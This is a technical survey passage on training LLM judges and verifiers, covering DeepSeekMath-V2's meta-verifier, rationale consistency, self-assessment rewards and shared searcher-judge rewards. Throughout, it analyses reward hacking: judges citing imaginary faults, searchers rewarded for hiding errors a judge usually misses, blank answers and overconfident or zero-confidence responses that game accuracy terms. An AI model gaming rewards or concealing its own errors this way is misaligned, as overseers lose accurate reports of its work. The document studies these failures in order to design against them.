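Gold labels keep the checker's mistakes out of the judge's reward, but a label that records only the verdict doesn't supervise the judge's reasons. Suppose a judge writes four reports on the unsound ten-case proof that n² + n is always even. In the first it explains that ten cases don't prove the claim, in the second it objects to an algebra step that the proof doesn't contain, in the third it says only that the proof lacks rigour, and in the fourth it accepts the proof. If the reward depends on the verdict alone, GRPO gives each of the three rejections an advantage of about +0.58 and the acceptance −1.73, so inventing an algebra mistake is reinforced as much as finding the real fault. Once the judge rejects the proof in all four reports, it learns nothing more from that proof, just as the searcher learned almost nothing when Arunkumar and colleagues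 rewarded only its decision.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how training a judge only on its verdicts affects its reasons. The judge compares two responses to a request and lists its reasons before choosing one. Experts had explained their own preferences for the same pairs, and GPT-5 split those explanations into separate points. Another model matches the judge's reasons to the experts' points, using each reason at most once. The judge's rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that its reasons cover.

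In one case, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second response and gave four reasons, including that the first response left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 chose the same response and gave three of the same reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose it but gave none of them. It praised the emoji and credited the response for saying its advertisements were under 100 characters.

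Training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on the kind of data used in training and from 0.239 to 0.168 on creative writing, which the training data did not cover. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. This decline was not visible in the verdict reward, which followed almost the same path as that of another judge that also had to give good reasons. Wang and colleagues think the judge stopped checking evidence because checking takes effort and hardly affects a reward for the verdict. Rationale consistency gives no credit for a valid reason that the experts didn't list, so a low score does not always mean that the judge was wrong. But the score depends little on which model does the matching, since two quite different models produced nearly identical scores.

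Existing models have the same problem with proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 888 model-written proofs that experts had analysed from beginning to end. GPT-5.5-xhigh, the best of the eleven at writing proofs, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its explanation also had to agree with the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with wrong or incomplete reasons. On average, the stricter standard lowered the models' scores on invalid proofs by 12.3 points.

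### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards its judge

The reward Shao and colleagues first used for DeepSeekMath-V2 had this weakness. Their judge, which they call a verifier, reads a problem and a proof without a reference solution, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof should get 1, a mostly sound proof with minor errors or missing details should get 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error should get 0.

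For training data, they collected 17,503 problems from contests on Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics website. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first drafts tended to be short and full of errors, so they had it revise each proof over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. If the expert's score is s and the judge's score is s′, the judge's reward is

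$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

as long as the report follows the required format. For a proof that the expert scored 0, a judge earns 1 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and nothing for a score of 1.

This reward sometimes favours a score the judge should consider unlikely. Suppose the expert's score has a 40% chance of being 0, a 20% chance of being 0.5 and a 40% chance of being 1. A score of 0 or 1 earns 0.5 on average, while a score of 0.5 earns 0.6, so the judge does best by choosing the least likely answer. Rewards based on distance can push a judge towards the middle in this way, and Singh and colleagues saw scores collapse to the middle in *V1*.

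Shao and colleagues were more concerned about the list of faults, which has no effect on the reward. A judge could score the ten-case proof 0, cite a nonexistent algebra mistake as the reason, and still receive the full reward of 1. A searcher using that report to revise its proof would look for a mistake that isn't there.

To solve this, they trained a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the judge's report and grades the report. They first trained a judge with the score reward alone. Experts then graded a set of its reports 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades through the same kind of reward. Under the grading instructions, it must check that the proof contains each fault the report lists and that the faults justify the score. A report gets 0 if all the faults it lists are imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. If all are real, it gets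 1, or 0.5 if its wording or score is wrong.

The judge then trained on the product

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms multiply, a judge cannot make up for a zero in one with a high value in another. The table applies this reward to a proof that the expert scored 0, assuming that the meta-verifier follows its instructions correctly.

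| Judge's report | Score reward | Meta-verifier's grade | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a real fault and scores the proof 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives one real and one imaginary fault and scores it 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives only an imaginary fault and scores it 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds no fault and scores it 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the meta-verifier gives full marks to a report that missed a fatal error because, under its instructions, a report that finds no faults counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. The meta-verifier therefore penalizes imaginary faults, and only the expert's score penalizes missed ones. If an expert mistakenly scores a flawed proof 1, a judge that misses the flaw earns 1, while a judge that finds it and scores the proof 0 earns nothing. The reward also doesn't require a complete list of errors, so a judge can earn 1 by naming one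 of several fatal errors.

After this training, the average grade of the judge's reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned those grades and also supplied the training reward, so the rise could reflect better reports, reports better suited to the meta-verifier, or both. Telling these apart would require expert grades for the same reports. Because accuracy did not fall, the judge can't have raised its grade simply by no longer reporting faults and accepting nearly every proof.

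### What the searcher earns for reporting its own errors

The searcher in DeepSeekMath-V2 also has to judge its own work. Shao and colleagues found that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge could easily find flaws. They therefore trained the searcher to follow each proof with a self-assessment in the judge's format, including a score s′. The judge reads the proof and gives it a score s, then grades the self-assessment as the meta-verifier would. The searcher's reward, when the format is right, is

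$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

where R_meta is the grade for the self-assessment. Most of the reward depends on the proof, and the rest depends on whether the searcher's score agrees with the judge's and whether the faults it reports are real.

| Proof | Judge's score | Searcher's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | Calls the proof correct | 1 |
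| Wrong | 0 | Reports the real error and scores itself 0 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | 0 | Calls the proof correct | 0 |
| Wrong | 1 | Calls the proof correct | 1 |
| Wrong | 1 | Reports the real error and scores itself 0 | 0.76 |

When the judge finds the error, the reward favours honesty. The searcher earns up to 0.24 for reporting the error and nothing for claiming success. If the judge gives a proof 0.5 because of a smaller fault, such as a gap, the searcher earns 0.62 for reporting the gap and 0.50 for calling the proof complete. The searcher earns the most for a sound proof that it recognizes as sound, so the reward also encourages it to find and repair errors before submitting.

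When the judge misses an error, reporting it lowers the searcher's reward by 0.24. This is because the formula compares the searcher's score with the judge's score, so it rewards accuracy only to the extent that the judge is right. Suppose the searcher has found an error that it can't repair, and the judge accepts a proof containing this error with probability q and otherwise scores it 0. Calling the proof correct earns an average of q, while reporting the error earns an average of 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q). Calling it correct earns more whenever q is more than one half, so the reward favours hiding any error that the judge usually misses.

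The prompt in Shao and colleagues' system describes the worst possible response as a wrong solution presented as correct, and adds, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" During training, however, the model is penalized only for errors the judge detects, so rewriting a faulty step until the judge overlooks it earns as much reward as repairing it.

### Passing checkpoints and labels between the roles

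Shao and colleagues trained the judge and the searcher alternately, using GRPO for both. In each round, they trained the judge first, then started the searcher from a saved copy of the judge's weights and trained it to write proofs. Before the next round, they combined both abilities in one model through rejection fine-tuning, in which a model produces many outputs and is trained on those that pass a filter. The next judge started from that combined model.

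Passing checkpoints back and forth lets each role build on what the other has learned, but it may also give them the same blind spots. *QED* (2026), an open-source system for proving research-level mathematics, began with one model writing and checking proofs in separate calls. The checker often missed subtle flaws in the proofs even though it could not see the prover's working, so the developers moved to a more independent checker. They report this from experience during development and did not run a controlled comparison. The problem may be smaller in DeepSeekMath-V2, whose judge had far more training as a judge than *QED*'s checker.

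As the searcher improved, its errors became harder to find, and the judge needed new labelled proofs to keep up. Experts at first labelled them with help from several of the judge's reports on each proof. Shao and colleagues later automated the process as follows:

1. The judge writes n independent reports on a proof.
2. For each report that lists faults, the model writes m meta-verifications, and the report is valid if most of them confirm its findings.
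3. If at least k valid reports give the lowest score that any report assigned, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If none of the reports contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1.
5. In any other case, the proof goes to an expert or leaves the data set.

Repeated reports can find errors that a single report usually misses. If the judge finds a particular error 5% of the time, eight reports will all miss it 66% of the time, but 64 will all miss it only 4% of the time. Training on the resulting label improves the judge by teaching it to find in one attempt what used to take dozens.

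If the judge never notices a certain kind of error, generating more reports won't reveal it. A proof with that error can then enter the judge's training data with the label 1, as if it were correct, and in the next round the judge earns full reward for finding nothing wrong with it.

This automatic process replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found the labels aligned well with expert judgments, but they don't give an agreement rate or say how they selected proofs for the checks. Errors in proofs labelled 1 would matter most here, because no later step checks those proofs again. *ScalePRM* (2025) faces a similar risk. It also trains verifiers without ground truth, and it asks a model to criticize each verification, including for having a correct label with an incorrect or incomplete explanation.

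### Which results experts graded

DeepSeekMath-V2's best-known results don't depend on its own judge's opinion, since experts graded the final proofs. Its other results do.

| Test | Who graded the proofs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Experts | Five of six problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | Four of six solved, with partial credit on another |
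| Putnam 2024, an undergraduate competition | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 Olympiad-style problems | DeepSeek's experts, following the benchmark's guidelines | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half and competitive on the advanced half |
| 91 in-house competition problems | Its own judge, by majority of eight reports | Ahead of GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
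| Olympiad shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Its own judge, by majority of 32 reports | Scores rose as the searcher made more revisions |

The comparison on the 91 in-house problems gives DeepSeekMath-V2 an advantage because its searcher, unlike GPT-5 and Gemini, had trained for high scores from versions of the judge that graded the test. The rising scores on the shortlist problems might also come partly from proofs that suit the judge better.

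For the three competitions, the system ran a much larger search, starting with 64 proofs for each problem and writing 64 reports on each proof. It then revised the highest-scoring proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. The final searcher both wrote and checked the proofs. Every problem that experts marked as fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real problems in its own proof. This is good evidence that the judge was useful on difficult mathematics, though the three competitions had only 24 problems in total. The results don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed, because every version that experts graded had trained with it.

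### Does rewarding the reasons make a better judge?

Kong and colleagues tested that contribution in their own system. They trained a 35-billion-parameter judge in two ways, rewarding either its verdict alone or both its verdict and the quality of its reasons. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, theirs, gpt-oss-120b, was given an expert's full analysis of the proof, so it could penalize the judge for missing errors as well as for reporting errors that didn't exist. Its grades agreed with expert assessments 96.7% of the time.

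On 94 held-out proofs, the judge trained on verdicts rejected 67.3% of the invalid ones, and the judge also trained on reasons rejected 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of the valid proofs. The difference is in the expected direction but amounts to fewer than five proofs. The training data made a larger difference. A judge trained with more expert-labelled proofs, many of them invalid, accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs that passed a check by strong models raised that figure to 81.4%, while the judge still rejected 77.0% of invalid proofs.

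Wang and colleagues found a clearer benefit on comparisons between general responses. They multiplied a reward for matching the experts' reasons by a reward for the correct verdict, so a judge needed both. A 30-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, compared with 75.7% after verdict-only training. Its rationale consistency rose from 0.251 before training to 0.372. They also used each judge to train another model. On creative-writing prompts, the model trained with the new judge scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the one trained with the verdict-only judge. On a set of hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

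Rewarding the reasons alone also failed. When Wang and colleagues tried it, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, since the verdict no longer affected the reward. Their method also needs experts to write out their reasons. Replacing those experts with a model would bring back the problem of learning from a flawed checker, because even the best existing models matched only about 40% of the experts' points.

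### Training a judge to give useful feedback

A meta-verifier grades the quality of a judge's report without showing what the report should have said. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, give the judge more detailed guidance. Their method is based on the observation that a model often can't find the error in a plausible solution by itself but can find it by comparing that solution with a correct one.

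They therefore use the same model in two roles. The teacher sees the problem, a searcher's attempt and the reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and training moves its probability for each word towards the probability that the better-informed teacher would assign. The full training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STV}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$$

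where training minimizes the total. The term L_OPD measures the distance between the student's and the teacher's probabilities, L_RL penalizes incorrect verdicts, and λ sets the balance between them. Once training ends, the judge works without reference solutions.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the judge in a loop in which a searcher revises its solution after each rejection, for up to 20 rounds. Qwen3-8B was both the searcher and the starting point for the judge. They used two sets of about 150 mathematics problems each. The searcher had solved none of the problems in the harder set in 32 attempts, and had solved those in the easier set in fewer than a fifth of its attempts.

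On the easier set, the searcher scored 20.6% with the untrained judge, slightly more with a judge trained on verdicts alone, and 27.4% with the method described above. On the harder set, that method reached 5.5%, up to twice the score with an untrained judge. The gain was much larger on the hardest problems in a science benchmark, where accuracy was 1.5% without a judge, 2.1% with the untrained judge and 21.0% with the trained one. Some of the trained judge's advantage over the verdict-only judge may come from having more information, because it learned from full reference solutions while the verdict-only judge learned only whether each answer was right.

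Wu and Raghunathan also tried a meta-verifier reward and found it had little effect. They used GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which they didn't have, so their result is only weak evidence of how well the original works.

A correct verdict can come with useless feedback. One of their examples asks how many triples of whole numbers a, b and c from 1 to 5 make (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) not divisible by 4. The answer is 48, and the searcher answered 54. The untrained judge correctly rejected the solution, but then calculated the count as 54 itself and concluded that the answer was "actually correct". A reward for the verdict alone would have given this report full marks, even though it didn't show the searcher what to change.

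The trained judge rejected the same solution for overlooking cases where some of the sums are even. Those are the right cases to check, because the product avoids being a multiple of 4 only when exactly one sum is even and that sum is not a multiple of 4. Training made the feedback more useful on average, but it is still sometimes incoherent. The same explanation mentions two factors that are even but not both divisible by 2, which is impossible. In another example, the trained judge criticizes a calculation of 140 hours and then gives 140 hours as the correct figure.

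To measure the value of feedback alone, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the judge's verdicts with the true ones and compared its feedback with a bare statement that the solution appeared to be wrong. On the easier set, the untrained judge's feedback raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over the bare statement, and the trained judge's raised it by a further 3.2.

They then used the trained judge to help improve a searcher. The judge stayed frozen and gave feedback during the loop, but the searcher's reward depended on whether its final answer matched the answer key. This searcher had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. After training with feedback, the accuracy of its first attempts, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier set and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the harder one. Bad feedback could still lead the searcher into wasted work, but the searcher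 would earn no reward for getting the judge to accept a wrong answer.

A reward for useful feedback has its own weakness if it leaves out the critic's verdict. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to assess a fixed searcher's answers and suggest changes to them. They first rewarded the critic when the searcher's revised answer was correct. The critic then tended to leave answers alone, which protected correct ones but did little to fix wrong ones. When they gave a larger reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the critic pushed for changes more often and spoiled more correct answers. Under each reward, it got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other. Both rewards used true answers, so the fault was that neither scored the critic's verdict.

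Xi and colleagues solved this by training the critic first on verdicts and then on revised answers. The second stage kept a smaller reward for the verdict and penalized the critic for moving away from its first-stage version. On MATH problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 65.1% and 69.3% for two earlier methods that rewarded only the revision. The searcher's final accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 44.5% and 46.1%. Removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered verdict accuracy to 77.7% and final accuracy to 47.3%. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards a critic for the accuracy of its verdict and the success of the revision, and reports that this produces deeper and more useful critiques than supervised fine-tuning alone.

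## What goes wrong when the searcher and the judge share a reward

A developer who trains a searcher and a judge together might reward both with the sum of the searcher's correctness and the judge's accuracy. The searcher can then raise its reward by writing answers that are easy to judge, such as a blank answer, which is obviously wrong.

### The gradient of a shared reward

Suppose the searcher writes an answer y with probability π(y), and the judge reads it and gives a verdict v with probability ρ(v | y). Let c(y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let m(y, v) be 1 if the verdict matches the truth and 0 if it doesn't. The shared reward is

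$$R = c(y) + \lambda\, m(y, v)$$

where λ sets how much the judge's accuracy counts. Averaged over answers and verdicts, it comes to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\bigl[c(y) + \lambda\,\bar m(y)\bigr], \qquad \bar m(y) = \sum_v \rho(v \mid y)\, m(y, v)$$

so m̄(y) is the judge's chance of giving the right verdict on y.

Now differentiate with respect to the searcher's weights θ. Only π(y) depends on them, and its derivative equals π(y) times the derivative of its logarithm, which gives

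$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_y\bigl[\,(c(y) + \lambda\,\bar m(y))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\,\bigr]$$

The last factor is the direction that makes y more likely, and the bracket before it sets how far training moves in that direction. The searcher therefore receives a reward of λm̄(y) when the judge is likely to be right about its answer, even if the answer is wrong.

For the judge's weights φ, the same steps give

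$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y,v}\bigl[\,m(y, v)\,\nabla_\phi \log \rho(v \mid y)\,\bigr]$$

Correctness drops out of the judge's update because c(y) is the same whatever the verdict. That leaves only the judge's own accuracy, while the searcher's update contains both rewards because the answer comes before the verdict and so gets credit for it too. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) gives a general method for differentiating through several sampling steps, and *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) describes the method's effect as reinforcing samples that led to a lower total cost.

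A developer can delete λm̄(y) from the searcher's update and leave the judge's update unchanged. This works even if one model plays both roles, because the answer and the verdict are separate pieces of text and each can have its own reward.

The extra term's one good effect is that it subtracts λ from the reward when the judge accepts a wrong answer. But a blank answer also avoids this penalty, because the judge never accepts it, and it takes no work to write.

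### When a blank answer earns more

Suppose an honest attempt at a problem is correct 60% of the time, and the judge is right about it 80% of the time. A blank answer is never correct, and the judge is always right about it.

| Problem | Honest attempt earns | Blank answer earns | Blank wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate: 60% correct, 80% judged accurately | 0.6 + 0.8λ | λ | λ > 3 |
| Hard: 5% correct, 70% judged accurately | 0.05 + 0.7λ | λ | λ > 1/6 |

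In general, if an honest attempt is correct with probability p and the judge is right about it with probability a, the blank answer wins when

$$\lambda > \frac{p}{1 - a}$$

The collapse starts on hard problems because they have a small p and often a low a. With λ = 1, the honest attempt still earns 1.4 on the moderate problem but only 0.75 on the hard one, compared with 1 in each case for the alternative.

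GRPO makes hard problems even more vulnerable to reward hacking. Suppose the model makes three honest attempts at a hard problem and leaves a fourth answer blank. All four are wrong, but the judge mistakenly accepts one of the attempts. With correctness alone, all four rewards are 0 and training changes nothing. With λ = 1, the misjudged attempt gets 0 and the others get 1, so the blank answer receives an advantage of +0.58, as do the two attempts that the judge rejected. Only the judge's accuracy distinguishes the four answers, and the blank never gets the lower reward.

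The judge in this example is poor. If it rejected every attempt at the hard problem without reading it, it would be right 95% of the time, and the threshold for λ would rise from 1/6 to 1. On any problem, a judge that rejects everything is right with probability 1 − p, which makes the threshold 1. A weight below 1 therefore protects against blank answers as long as the judge is right at least that often on every problem, which a developer can't count on early in training.

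Whether blank answers spread to easier problems depends on the mix of moderate and hard problems in training. A blank is the same output for every question, like the shared error in Li and colleagues' multiplication task. At λ = 1, updates from moderate problems make blanks less likely, while updates from hard problems make them more likely. A searcher that can tell moderate problems from hard ones could learn to leave only the hard ones blank.

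### When the answer and the judgment are one response

Some models state a confidence along with each answer, so they act as searcher and judge in a single response. If one reward covers the whole response, the part given for accurate confidence also reinforces the answer. The model can then learn to answer wrongly, or abstain, so that a low confidence is accurate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this failure "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

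Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proved that one shared reward of this kind is safe. It adds the correctness c of the answer to a Brier score, which penalizes the squared distance between the stated confidence q and the outcome. With an adjustable weight k on the second part, the reward is

$$R = c - k\,(q - c)^2$$

and Damani and colleagues used k = 1. A model with a chance p of being right does best to state q = p, and it then earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The wrong answer wins when k is greater than 1/(1 − p), so no question makes it worthwhile if k is 1 or less. At k = 2, it wins on every question that the model has less than an even chance of answering. Tan and colleagues list the same limit of 1 for this family of rewards.

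Replacing the squared distance with the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome removes the protection. At a weight of 1, even a model with a 60% chance of being right earns about −0.07 on average for an honest answer, but it can earn close to 0 by answering wrongly with almost no confidence. With a smaller weight, the problem still occurs, but on harder questions.

At k = 1, trying a hard question earns barely more than giving up. A calibrated model with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average for trying and 0 for giving up. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains agents that use tools, calls this weakness a "safe failure" loophole, because a correct answer given with zero confidence earns no more than a wrong answer given with zero confidence. It tries cutting k to 1/3, which raises the 0.0025 to about 0.034, and also tries a reward in which every correct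 answer scores higher than every wrong one.

The proof also compares only calibrated responses. An overconfident model that states 50% on the same question earns −0.2 on average, so it can raise its reward by either giving up or lowering its confidence. The better response is to keep trying and state 5%, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to do this.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, with some of those passages removed. The model trained on the combined reward answered 62.1% correctly, against 63.0% with a reward for correctness alone. Its average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. A second model trained only to predict whether the first was right left a gap of 0.07. On other question sets, accuracy was 56.2% with the combined reward and 53.9%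 with correctness alone. Tan and colleagues report that selective hacking appears on practical datasets when the reward permits it, and that rewards meeting their conditions resist it.

A shared reward can work if the developer has an answer key and a suitable reward formula. The developer can also avoid the problem by rewarding the model's report on its answer separately, as in training on confessions.

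### One model in both roles: V1

For V1's single model, Singh and colleagues write the combined objective as

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{Gen}}(\theta) + \lambda\, J_{\text{PairVerif}}(\theta)$$

with λ = 1. The searcher's reward is 1 if its program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The judge reads two programs for the same problem and scores each from 1 to 10, and the system rescales the scores to v between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a program that passes the tests and 0 for one that fails, the judge's reward is

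$$r_{\text{verif}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in \{A, B\}} \mathbb{1}\bigl(|v_i - c_i| \le 0.2\bigr)\,\bigl(1 - |v_i - c_i|\bigr)$$

The first factor is 1 when the score is within 0.2 of the truth and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.8 for a correct program contributes 0.8, and a score of 0.7 contributes nothing.

Singh and colleagues added this threshold to prevent what they call the safe bet collapse, in which the judge gives every program a score of about 0.5. They attribute the collapse to hedging, since a score of 0.5 is never badly wrong. But hedging doesn't raise the average reward. Without the threshold, if the judge estimates that a program is correct with probability q, its expected reward is q for a score of 1, 1 − q for a score of 0, and 0.5 for a score of 0.5, so one of the extremes does at least as well as the middle. (With DeepSeekMath-V2's three-level labels, the middle score can be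 the best guess.) Still, a judge that can't yet tell good programs from bad would gain little by moving away from 0.5. The threshold changes that by cutting the reward for 0.5 to zero.

The other failure they describe is the empty solution loop, the collapse from the worked example. If the judge trains on pairs of wrong programs, the searcher may start to produce empty or trivially wrong ones. The judge's reward then rises because it can easily score them near 0. To prevent this, they train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

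The pairing rule would discourage the searcher from submitting blank programs even if its reward included the judge's accuracy. Suppose the searcher writes two programs for the hard problem above, and the first is an honest attempt. If the second is blank, the pair enters training only when the first succeeds, so the blank receives an average reward of 0.05λ. If the second is also an honest attempt, at least one succeeds 9.75% of the time, and the second receives an average of 0.05 + 0.068λ, assuming the judge's accuracy stays at 70%. The honest attempt receives more than the blank at every λ, and the same holds for the moderate problem.

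The rule removes pairs in which both programs are wrong, so if any remaining pair contains two correct programs, more than half of the programs the judge sees are correct. A judge that can't tell correct programs from wrong ones then gets the most reward by accepting everything. Singh and colleagues do not report whether their judge became more lenient.

### What V1 gained

The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, trained for 150 steps on problems from a set of 24,000. Every method generated eight responses per problem. The ordinary baseline wrote eight programs, and the joint model wrote four programs and four judgments. The table gives the joint model's advantage, in percentage points, on three programming benchmarks scored by hidden tests rather than by the model's own judge.

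| Benchmark | First attempt, against training on programs alone | Best of 16, against joint training with a judge that scores one program at a time |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | +2.9 | +6.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | +2.7 | +6.8 |
| CodeContests | +8.7 | +7.3 |

For the best-of-16 figures, the pairwise judge ran a tournament in which it compared each program with at least two others, then used its remaining comparisons on programs with similar records. Scoring programs one at a time is a poor basis for selection because many programs tie. In one example from an untrained model, the judge gave 12 of 16 programs a perfect score of 10, and nine of those were wrong. Pairwise comparison can also fail, as in one example from a test on real software bugs, where the judge preferred an elaborate wrong patch to a simple correct one.

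Singh and colleagues also tested whether the judge needs to train on the searcher's current programs. For comparison, they trained the judge on eight programs per problem that the untrained model had written before the run, while the searcher learned as usual. Training on current programs gave better results on all three benchmarks. The searcher and judge shared one set of weights in both versions, so the comparison shows that fresh data helps but not whether a separate judge with the same fresh data would have done as well.

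### How could the empty solution loop arise?

As Singh and colleagues describe their training, the searcher has no reason to write empty programs. Its reward comes only from the tests, and an empty program earns 0. The researchers compute the judge's advantage only on the text of its judgments.

The loop could still arise if the judge's reward entered the searcher's update. J_PairVerif is an average over programs that the searcher wrote, so its full gradient includes the term λm̄(y). A training setup that gave one total reward to both the searcher's text and the judge's would also include this term. Standard GRPO on the judgments omits it because it treats the programs as part of the judge's prompt.

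Because the searcher and the judge share weights, training the judge can also change the searcher. When every program for a hard problem fails, the searcher's advantages are all zero, so any updates from that problem come from the judgments. If those updates happened to make empty programs more likely, nothing from that problem would counteract them. But they would have no systematic tendency to favor empty programs, because the judge's updates don't depend on whether they make the next program easier to judge.

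The evidence doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the loop happened at all. Singh and colleagues report no run without the pairing rule and no count of empty programs. They state in an appendix that leaving out the 0.2 threshold made the searcher's performance collapse, but they give no figures. If that is right, a badly rewarded judge can harm a searcher that shares its weights, even when the searcher's own reward is sound. They also describe a collapse unrelated to judging, in which the model filled its code with comments, ran out of space and earned 0 until they told it not to put its reasoning inside the program. The empty solution loop is best treated as a plausible hazard that they designed against but did not measure.

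### Learning to judge can improve the searcher

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about the indirect route because the searcher received no reward. The researchers had a model answer mathematics problems and then say whether a given answer was correct. They rewarded only the verdict, which they checked against the answer key. If training a model to judge its own answers were enough to make those answers worse, they should have got worse in this run.

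Instead, the model solved about as many problems as one trained directly to solve them. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5. It also includes results for three ways of combining the two kinds of training.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
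| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating between the two | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

The largest model trained only to judge also used about a quarter as many words and symbols per problem as the one trained to solve. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to notice its own errors and stopped making checks that changed nothing. To test this, they gave models partial solutions with planted mistakes, and the model trained to judge recovered from the mistakes more often. Training to solve did not reliably improve judging. On another model's solutions, it lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's judging accuracy from 59.8% to 55.2%, while training to judge raised it to 65.7%.

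This run had protections much like V1's pairing rule. Chen and colleagues discarded malformed answers and every problem on which all the answers were wrong, then gave the judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Blank answers could hardly have filled the training data, so the result doesn't show what would happen without those filters.

Alternating the two kinds of training scored 0.9 to 3.1 points higher on average than combining them in each step, across all three model sizes. Chen and colleagues argue that solving dominates when a single step contains both. Their comparison varies the timing of the updates and doesn't test whether the searcher should receive the judge's reward. Alternating also did worse on some individual tests. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 5.6% on the 2025 AIME competition with alternating training, compared with 8.1% when trained on solving alone.

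### Replacing a separate judge

In V1 and in Chen and colleagues' work, the searcher never needed its own judge for a reward because the tests or the answer key supplied one. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, trained a single model that also scores its own answers to open-ended requests, where there is no key. They mixed three kinds of data:

- For mathematics and programming problems, the searcher's reward depends on whether its answer is right.
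- For sets of responses that people or other models have already ranked, the judge scores all the responses, and its reward depends on how well its order matches the given one.
- For open-ended requests, the model writes several responses and then scores them together, and each response's score is its reward.

The judge's reward on ranked responses is Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between two orderings:

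$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sign}\bigl[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\bigr]$$

Here N is the number of responses, s_i is the judge's score for response i, and g_i is its place in the given ranking, with higher numbers for better responses. Each pair of responses adds 1 if the judge orders it correctly and subtracts 1 if not. If the given ranking is A, B, C and the judge ranks them A, C, B, two pairs agree and one doesn't, so τ is 1/3. A judge that gives every response the same score gets 0, so rating everything as average earns no reward.

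The searcher and judge share weights, but the searcher never receives the judge's reward for accuracy. The model also gains nothing from general leniency, because raising every score in a GRPO group by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged. It would still gain from a systematic preference, such as one for long answers. Rankings from outside the model are the only direct check on such preferences. When trained on mathematics and programming problems without these rankings, the model scored 62.4 on RewardBench, a test of judging. It scored 84.7 when trained on ranked responses instead of those problems.

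Lu and colleagues compared this model with a searcher trained against a separate, frozen judge that scores responses in the same format.

| Starting model | Instruction following: separate judge | Instruction following: single model | Mathematics: separate judge | Mathematics: single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 44.8 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
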